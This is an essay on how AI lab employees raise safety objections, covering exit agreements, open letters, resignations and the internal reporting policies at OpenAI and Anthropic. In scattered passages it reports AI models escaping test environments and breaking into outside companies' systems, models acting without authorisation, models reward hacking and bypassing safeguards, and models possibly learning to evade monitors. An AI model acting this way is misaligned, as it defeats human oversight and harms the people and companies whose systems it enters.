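Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit terms. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, puts that at 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to say that the terms existed, and they became public a few weeks later.

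OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Piper's report the next day in posts that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision an embarrassment and said he had not known about it. Piper then obtained company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Altman may not have read the terms he signed, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

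On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo later signed *A Right to Warn*.

In July, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI had made staff waive their federal right to the rewards the SEC pays for some tips. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the complaint asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave Reuters the document, and the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

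Altman's statement that OpenAI never enforced the clause may well be true, but the threat could discourage criticism without enforcement. For a former employee with $2 million in vested equity who sees a one in ten chance of losing it, publishing a critical blog post has an expected cost of $200,000. If nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company has no need to enforce the clause.

It is harder to say how much criticism the agreements suppressed. AIWI cites an online estimate that they bound more than 500 former employees, but those with no complaints could sign without giving up anything they cared about. The secrecy clause may have done as much damage as the threat, because it prevented former employees from telling one another that they had objected to the terms. This left them as isolated as Darley and Latané's students.

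### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that they could act together. On 17 November, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, with a largely new board.

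Observers have offered several explanations for the signatures. Many employees liked Altman and credited him with the company's success. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed along with the company. The board was easy to distrust because it had given staff almost no explanation for removing Altman. A law firm's review later concluded that the removal came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, so employees were not clearly choosing between safety and their shares.

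Peer pressure probably played a part too. The first people to sign took a risk, but once most of the company had signed, holding out was riskier. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had heard they must choose between his return and the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid to cross him.

More than 90% of staff signed the letter, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman. Because people with quite different motives all signed, we can't tell from the letter which explanation matters most. It would help to know who signed in the first few hours, and whether people with little equity were slower to sign than people with a lot.

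A Brookings article attributes the power of lab staff to their scarcity. An accomplished technologist once told the venture capitalist who wrote it that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown, but losing a whole team could still be fatal to a lab.

Scarcity would also help staff who wanted to delay a training run, but November 2023 was otherwise an unusually easy case. The signers were defending a popular boss and the value of their own shares, and another employer had promised to hire them all. People who objected to a training run would be opposing their boss and might lower the value of their shares. They would also need to find colleagues who agreed with them before they had any collective power.

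### "Better us than our rivals"

People who keep quiet for the money are unlikely to say so to a colleague, since it is much easier to say that the lab has to stay at the frontier because its rivals are worse. In a resignation thread reported by Nolan, Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks well but "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, similarly wrote in a personal post that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

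Marks also wrote that concern rises with seniority among employees. Senior people tend to hold the most equity, so if Marks is right, many of those with the most money at stake see the danger and believe they have a good reason to carry on. That would mean money doesn't discourage objection mainly by keeping people from seeing the danger.

This reasoning now appears in the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. In that case, it says, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, while the more careful ones could no longer carry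 out useful research on safety. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are competing to build the first extremely powerful model. The chance of disaster is 15% if the careless lab wins, 5% if the careful lab wins, and 2% if the careful lab wins after taking a month to fix its monitoring.

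| The careful lab's choice | Chance that the careless lab wins | Overall chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 30% | 8% |
| Pause for a month | 35% | about 6.6% |
| Pause for six months | 60% | 9.8% |

The six-month pause makes disaster more likely, even though it makes the careful lab's own model safer, while the one-month pause makes disaster less likely. With these numbers, any pause long enough to fix the monitoring is worthwhile if the careless lab's chance of winning stays below about 46%.

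Inside a lab, people can apply the argument about the six-month pause to every request. If a pre-training engineer asks for a month to finish the monitoring, a manager can answer that the company must not fall behind. On this view, an objection does more harm at a more careful lab, because it slows down the company that ought to win. Resigning looks no better, since the replacement may worry less. The engineer may conclude that a responsible person should stay and keep working.

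There are serious reasons to think the argument is correct. One lab can't stop the others. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August 2026 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, and a pause at Anthropic would not have prevented this. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models because some dangers may not appear in weaker ones. A lab at the frontier can also develop cheap safety measures for others to copy and try out rules that governments might later impose on everyone. If it drops out, it loses most of this influence, and its customers and researchers may go to less careful companies.

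People who sincerely hold this view should want all the labs to slow down together, and some do. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause across countries, although the company was also preparing to list its shares. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement also calls for international action.

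But staff at every lab can make the same argument, and at most one lab can be the most careful. A careful lab may also speed up the others by competing with them, which the table leaves out. Its good influence on them is uncertain too. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that rival labs' similar safety frameworks don't prove that they followed Anthropic, because pressure from regulators, which all the labs face, could also explain the similarity. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

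Fear of rivals may also be exaggerated. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up, but that there sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Short pauses seem possible. Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Anthropic still raised a record sum from investors a few months later.

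Anthropic's change of policy makes some objections harder to win. Under the old policy, an engineer who thought the company's safeguards were inadequate could appeal to a promise that didn't depend on what other labs did. Now the engineer may also have to argue about what OpenAI or a Chinese lab would do during a pause, and a pre-training engineer knows even less about that than about the monitoring team's results.

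The argument about rivals is especially hard to judge for people whose wealth depends on the answer. The philosopher Carlsmith addressed this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* when he took a job at Anthropic in late 2025. He took seriously the possibility that the company does more harm than good. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose its value, but he acknowledged that the equity might still distort his judgement.

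### Computing power, projects and visas

Managers can make an objector's work harder without changing their pay. Research at a lab requires computing power, and Brookings notes that leaders control the budgets for training runs that can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had given products priority over safety. Less than a year earlier, the company had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to the team's work.

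Since Leike's complaint more than two years ago, people inside the labs have reported similar shortages of staff and time. In AIWI's collection of anonymous disclosures to journalists, OpenAI insiders said in April 2025 that the company had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI also lists a report that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm these accounts. The accounts concern what companies chose to fund, and there seems to be no good public evidence on how often managers withhold computing power from individuals who object.

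Such evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose the pre-training engineer wants 200 chips for a week to check whether the monitoring still works on a larger model. The manager has ten requests for the same chips and turns this one down. If the engineer criticised the training run a month earlier, the refusal could be retaliation, but the manager would probably have had to refuse most of the requests regardless. Decisions about promotions and interesting projects are just as hard to interpret. An engineer who worries about them may keep quiet even if the manager would never have held criticism against anyone.

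Well-known researchers have more protection, because other labs want to hire them. Brookings mentions pay packages of $5 million a year or more for the best researchers. It also suggests that new employees may be more enamoured of the company and more hesitant to ask critical questions. They have had less time to build a reputation that would get them another job.

Some employees also depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Changing employers can also disrupt an application for permanent residence that has already taken years. A sought-after AI researcher may well find a new sponsor within 60 days, but the most likely sponsor is another AI company, which may be wary of hiring someone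 who has just criticised the industry in public. If the researcher has a partner on a dependent visa and children at a local school, the whole family may have to leave.

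## Have staff outside safety teams raised safety concerns?

More than a thousand lab employees, many of them in jobs outside safety, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, even though pay, loyalty and visas can discourage staff from speaking out. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for managing the speed of automated AI research, in case it starts moving too fast for humans to control. These tools would need to include verification because, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, a lab that slows down wants proof that its rivals have slowed down too.

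The statement came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from its launch day, 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked at smaller AI companies and at firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. By early September the list had passed 1,300 signatories.

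### Counting the signatories by job

Many signatories listed a job title. The table uses only these titles to sort the 867 named signatories and estimate how many work outside safety. "Safety" includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and preparedness (testing for dangerous abilities).

| What the title shows | Named signatories |
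| --- | --- |
| No title given | 383 |
| "Member of Technical Staff" and nothing more | 228 |
| A general research or engineering title | 108 |
| Work outside safety | 85 |
| Safety work | 42 |
| A senior executive | 12 |
| Security, or AI's effects on society | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 719 people, or 83% of those named, and their titles don't show whether they work on safety.

The 85 people in other work include seven in pre-training (six of them at OpenAI), three in robotics, three in recruiting and nine in sales. One of the salespeople is an Anthropic account executive who sells to the public sector. The categories are a little rough, since one of the recruiters hires safety researchers.

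About 85 people with identifiable jobs outside safety signed the statement, roughly twice the number of identifiable safety staff. That ratio could be badly wrong for the full list because some signatories' titles don't show what they work on. Jan Leike, who once helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, is listed only with the word "Anthropic". The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 also signed without mentioning safety. Uninformative titles hide other kinds of work too. Nicholas Joseph signed as a "Member of Technical Staff", and only his comment on the statement shows that he leads pre-training at Anthropic.

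Even if two-thirds of the signatories do work outside safety, safety staff were probably much more likely to sign. If they made up 5% of the labs' employees and a third of the signatories, each would have been more than nine times as likely to sign as a colleague in another role. The 5% figure is a guess, because the labs don't publish the share of their employees who work on safety.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its total number of employees on LinkedIn. Trask got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

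The Anthropic figure looks about right, because LinkedIn's count of 5,567 is close to the roughly 5,300 employees the company had when it listed its shares. The OpenAI figure is much less certain. LinkedIn lists 10,473 people there, but OpenAI had only about 4,000 staff in 2025. Using the smaller number would raise the share who signed to nearly 9%. The Google figure isn't very useful, because the headcount covers only DeepMind while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

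About one in ten Anthropic employees signed. Some of the others may never have been invited. According to thezvi, the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, which would also explain why so many famous names are on the list.

### How much did signing cost?

Signing this statement was much easier than opposing one's own lab. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed it. The signatories asked the government to act but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

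The wording also made the statement easy to sign. thezvi thinks the organisers chose "pacing" over "pause", asked only for preparation, and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. He approves because he thinks a blunter statement would have attracted fewer people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticised the statement for "softpedaling". He pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is small or very large. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed that much about its safety.

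People with very different views signed the same text, and seventy of them had added public comments by launch day. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield at Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works in robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

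Very few signatories criticise their own employer in these comments. A Google employee, Swante Scholz, wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics." Nobody else is as direct about their own company, although many criticise the industry or its incentives. None of the 70 asks their employer to delay a particular training run.

All four people who signed *A Right to Warn* while working at OpenAI in 2024 withheld their names. Two years later, most of the 330 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave theirs. This is what one would expect if signing *Pacing the Frontier* carried little risk and people hide their names when they fear their employer, though the earlier group was tiny and had accused the companies of silencing staff.

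Nearly a quarter of the signatories still stayed anonymous. Some may have worried about a manager who disagreed with the chief executive, and others may not have wanted strangers to find them online. The named signatories may also have taken more risk than it appears, because most signed by launch day and may not have known that their employers would endorse the statement.

The signatures show that people in pre-training, sales and recruiting will publicly take a position on a danger outside their own work when their leaders agree with them, but not whether they would ask their employer to delay a training run if rivals were not delaying theirs.

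However, the list may have made later objections easier. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner, a Google software engineer, hoped that coordination would become possible once staff at each lab could see that staff at the others also wanted to slow down.

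Joseph, Anthropic's head of pre-training, is on the list. He wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments, and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". A worried pre-training engineer at Anthropic can now see his name there and has less reason to fear that the worry will seem strange, though the engineer may still lose an argument about the next training run.

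### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon also signed the statement, without listing a job title. He was on Anthropic's pre-training team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. About six weeks after the statement came out, he resigned and explained why on X.

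He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought Anthropic's staff at least understood the risks, but OpenAI's had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, his main charge is that both companies care more about beating their competitors than about safety.

Coxon was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities with less and less human help. He expected superhuman systems to arrive soon, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He said some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. In an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026), he said that AI is safe to use today and that the danger is in more powerful systems.

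He also asked researchers at other labs to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions, Nolan reports.

The posts came from someone few people outside the labs had heard of, but they reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports more than 115 million views for the post announcing his resignation. Views are the safer measure, because one person can view a post several times.

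Coxon is the closest real counterpart to the pre-training engineer. His complaint was about the labs' direction. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, and he released no documents that an outsider could check. He had learned a lot about how fast models were improving from three years of training them, but that did not make him an expert on whether alignment methods would work on a superintelligence.

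Two colleagues who are experts on that question backed him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Nolan quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but CNN reported a figure under 10%.

The other was Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was posting in a personal capacity. He thinks researchers can push models towards better behaviour but can't yet align them reliably. He also pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of tests and into real companies without anyone asking them to.

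Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-related exits or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023, and named Hubinger's support among the things that set Coxon's exit apart. That support also matters for deference. A pre-training engineer who keeps quiet because the safety team seems calm now knows that at least two of its senior members are concerned.

But Hubinger and Marks's warning that AI is extremely dangerous was not unpopular inside Anthropic. The company's leaders had been saying the same for years, and both men had signed the July statement alongside their chief executive. It would have been riskier to say that Anthropic should stop its next training run.

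Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the resignation. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Days later, Dario Amodei said that AI development needed to slow down, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this was a response to Coxon, since Amodei had already signed a request for the means to slow down.

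### Testimony in New York

On 5 October 2026, Coxon testified before the New York City Council. He came voluntarily and in person (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). Two other former lab researchers testified remotely under subpoena: Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit terms, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind.

Coxon told the council he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. He blamed a start-up culture of moving fast and fixing things afterwards, which he thought was fine for a photo-sharing app. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

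His claim about code is probably the most useful part of his testimony, because it describes his own work. Other evidence supports the first half of the claim. Nolan reports that Anthropic argued in research published in June that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Alex Cloud, an Anthropic employee, wrote in a comment on the July statement that he had stopped writing code himself and now gave Claude high-level instructions.

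The second half, about careless checking, rests on Coxon's word. If he is right, the code that trains or monitors the next model may contain faults that no person has looked for. A safety researcher who studies finished models could easily miss the careless checking, while an engineer who approves dozens of changes a day would know about it. An outside inspector with access to review records could measure how long staff spend on each change and how often they reject one.

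Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). Graham said the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that people had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks. He was replying to the council, not to Coxon's particular claims.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked every company witness to give a number for the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know the number and did not think it mattered, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". But Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that they can keep those models under human control. An OpenAI engineer who doubts the monitoring for the next training run could quote that statement to a manager and ask to see the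 case.

Before the hearing, Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward, openly or in confidence. The three insiders who testified against the companies had all left their jobs, and the current employees at the hearing were there to represent the companies.

### Other objections from outside a person's own field

Few other objections by non-specialists in 2025 and 2026 are nearly as well documented as Coxon's. Most of the public evidence is short comments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that nobody yet knows how to control AI smarter than humans, and called building it anyway "insane and suicidal".

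Edwards-Appell's comment is as alarming as anything Coxon wrote, and it appeared six weeks earlier under a current employee's name, but it received far less attention. Perhaps people take a warning more seriously when the speaker loses a job over it, or perhaps few people saw the comment because it was one of 70 at the bottom of a long web page.

Alex Turner's case is a little different because he is an alignment researcher, but he objected to Google's contract with the Pentagon, and negotiating military contracts was not part of his job. Stan reports Turner's testimony that he tried to stop the deal by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of suggested terms and forms of oversight. According to Turner, Google signed the contract before its senior policy staff had finished their review.

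This is Turner's own account, and others at Google may remember it differently. Detert and Edmondson found that people hesitate to raise a problem without solid data or a solution. If his account is accurate, Turner went further, bringing a long and detailed solution to the top of the organisation, and still did not get an answer in time. Other staff at Google and OpenAI had also objected to military work earlier in the year, in the "We Will Not Be Divided" petition.

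### What people say in private

The claim that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released comes from Mills's November 2026 report for Axios. The report allows a rough comparison between anonymous and signed comments. If lab employees are more worried than they admit under their own names, the anonymous sources should sound more worried than the named ones.

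The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what to do next. Some thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and never release them.

One reason for their concern was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward without doing the task properly, and may bypass safeguards to do so. A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

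Some staff have publicly expressed fears almost as strong as these. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. A company trying to hide its employees' worries probably wouldn't let its leaders say such things.

The anonymous sources differ from the public commenters mainly in what they say about their own bosses. They told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Nobody made either accusation in the 70 public comments in July. Lab employees seem quite free to say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but much less free to criticize how a particular executive is handling that risk.

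There are other possible explanations. In the four months between the two sets of remarks, the models improved and Anthropic listed its shares. Some people may have lost confidence in their leaders since July. People will also say more about executives when a reporter asks about them than when a website invites comments on a statement about international cooperation.

Five of the 70 people who commented in July withheld their names, but none of the five criticised their own company. One, at Anthropic, wrote that outsiders suspect the labs of exaggerating for marketing, when the real debate inside is whether AI will advance beyond human control in two years or in four. Another, at Meta, thought people had exaggerated the models' hacking abilities. Five comments are too few to settle much about the effect of anonymity, though all 70 people were answering the same invitation.

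It is also unclear how many of Mills's sources work outside safety. She describes some as researchers and others simply as employees, and a few were outside the companies. Two dozen people would be well under 1% of the combined staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources may be right that many colleagues agree with them, but people tend to discuss their worries with those who share them, so an employee with ten worried friends can easily overestimate how many people at a company of 5,000 are worried.

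In response, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Like the more worried employees, Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Objections that nobody records

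This evidence covers only objections that somebody made public. It leaves out engineers who raised a concern with a manager and either got a good answer or dropped the subject after a bad one.

Suppose 100 people at each of two labs object to something in a given year. At the first lab, managers satisfy 60 of them, 38 give up, and two resign and post their reasons online. At the second, managers satisfy only ten, 88 give up because they are frightened, and two resign and post their reasons. Outsiders see two angry former employees in each case, so they can't tell which lab listens, and they may conclude that hardly anyone at either lab objects.

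Turner's 25 pages are an example of how an internal objection can stay hidden. The public heard of them because he left Google and described them in an essay in July. If he had stayed or left quietly, he would look to outsiders like an employee who had no objection to the contract.

The missing cases also distort comparisons between companies. Nearly half of the July signatures and the year's most famous resignation came from Anthropic. Its staff may be more worried than staff at other companies, they may feel safer saying so, or the statement's organisers may have had more friends there. According to thezvi, xAI was conspicuously missing from the list. Its engineers may think the danger is exaggerated, they may have sensed that their employer would not welcome a signature, or they may not have been asked to sign.

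Successful objections may be the hardest to find. If a pre-training engineer persuaded a manager to wait a month for better monitoring, the company would have little reason to announce who had raised the problem. An employee's objection may have contributed to the pre-training delay that Anthropic mentioned to Mills, or managers may have planned the delay from the beginning.

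## How can an employee object inside a lab?

Most objections at a lab probably begin as ordinary conversation. An employee can post in a company chat channel, ask a question at a staff meeting, write a memo or message an executive directly. Alex Turner, for example, sent a 25-page memo about a military contract directly to the head of Google DeepMind.

An engineer who posts an objection in a channel with 500 members lets colleagues know that somebody is worried, and would learn from a few replies in agreement that others are too. But the engineer's name stays on the complaint for as long as the company stores its messages, and the post may embarrass a manager in front of the team, which Detert and Edmondson found employees try to avoid. A private memo spares the manager that embarrassment, but if the manager ignores it, nobody else finds out about the concern.

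There is little public evidence on how often staff use these routes or what happens when they do. Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to release future models at all, which suggests they can argue fairly openly. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these arguments change a decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic both encourage informal discussion. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends "normal business channels" for most safety concerns, because judging those concerns takes a lot of context. Anthropic runs a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements and a separate alert system for emergencies involving harmful use of its services.

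OpenAI employees who discuss their concerns in a group chat on their own phones could get into trouble, because the company's examples of misconduct include using communication channels it hasn't approved. The company has ordinary reasons for this rule, since courts can demand business records and spies would like to read the messages. But the rule makes it harder for employees to find out privately whether anyone shares their doubts.

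### OpenAI's policy

Formal channels are mainly for concerns that conversation hasn't settled. OpenAI says its anonymous reporting system, the Integrity Line, dates to April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company published a three-page reporting policy that October, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026.

The new policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. It doesn't list former employees, though an appendix extends the protections to them in the European Union where the law requires it.

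OpenAI distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing, new risks from more capable models, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

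At OpenAI, someone who suspects misconduct can tell a manager, HR, the legal team, security investigators or Compliance, the department that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. They can also use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to work out whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may also notify its board's Audit Committee.

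Compliance reviews escalated safety concerns with experts on the subject. They check whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. If Compliance isn't satisfied on both points, it can take the concern to senior leaders or to one of two safety bodies.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's risks and advises the company's leaders, who can overrule it. The board's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay a release since 2024. The policy gives employees no direct route to either body, so they depend on Compliance to pass on their concerns.

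OpenAI says this review is not "a formal investigation". It promises a reply within two days and an update within 30 only in its instructions on misconduct. For a safety concern, Compliance promises to tell the employee when the review is over but sets no deadline.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning that they reasonably believe something is wrong. Its definition of retaliation includes demoting people, reducing their responsibilities and deliberately isolating them, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a bad review after making a report may find it hard to prove that the review was retaliation.

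Staff may also go to a government agency at any time without telling OpenAI, but leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct. The EU appendix notes that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure, for example when the danger is imminent, so an engineer in Dublin may be allowed to go public when one in San Francisco is not.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) had no separate process for safety concerns. It treated breaking a safety rule as misconduct, but directed complaints about the company's strategic priorities, research plans, product launches or general direction to the teams responsible for them. An engineer who thought the next training run was reckless would have had to raise this with the people planning the run. The compliance team can now escalate such complaints.

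Some of the changes are less helpful. The new policy no longer explicitly prohibits staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Instead, OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity and says it can't access the metadata that would identify someone. OpenAI has also dropped its request that employees not investigate for themselves. This gives them more freedom to check the facts, but taking documents out of the company's systems still counts as theft unless the law protects it.

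The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's old Raising Concerns policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five most critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun rewriting the policy, so it is unclear how much difference the review made.

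AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the legal team, which had been heavily involved before, has a duty to protect the company, not the employee. It called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab, but found no right of appeal and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It also doubted that employees could enforce in court any of OpenAI's promises that go beyond existing law.

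### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. A second, unpublished policy covers violations of the law and of other company rules.

Anthropic had an anonymous channel by 2024, when *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* described it as recent. The company published the rules for using it in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first lab to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. This credit is a little generous, because a California law requiring large AI developers to have an anonymous channel took effect two weeks later.

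Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though outside research partners and testers also seem able to use the channel. An employee files a report through software from NAVEX, an outside company. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the safety framework. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held this role in December 2025. A report about the officer's own behaviour goes to the company's president instead.

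One Anthropic employee who tried the system said online that they couldn't remember the name of the internal link, but searched for it and found a two-page policy with a link to the outside tool. People can use the tool from a personal device, even after they leave the company. Each reporter gets a random password, so someone who reports anonymously can log in later to answer Anthropic's questions.

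The main weakness of Anthropic's system is who receives the reports. An employee who thinks the company has broken its safety framework has to tell the officer responsible for making sure it doesn't. That officer will at least understand the complaint and have the authority to act on it. Complaints about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who isn't much more independent, since she is, like the officer, a founder and is also the chief executive's sister.

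In March 2026 Anthropic published a new version, which it had released internally in February. Anthropic says it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option suits an engineer who has noticed something odd but isn't ready to accuse anyone.

### The wrong version of the model

Suppose the pre-training engineer sees in training records that the safety team ran its final tests on a version of the model saved on 3 March. The company released a version from 24 March, after three more weeks of training. Its public safety report doesn't mention the difference.

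Changing a model after its final tests may be harmless. A small correction to its tone is unlikely to make it dangerous, but in three weeks of training it could learn to get around a monitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked whether companies had released the same version they tested. Google DeepMind answered that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests, and that the summary it published with the model had not mentioned them. Anthropic and Meta answered that they had released the version they tested. The answer printed for OpenAI is probably a misprint, because it repeats Google's, including the name of Google's model.

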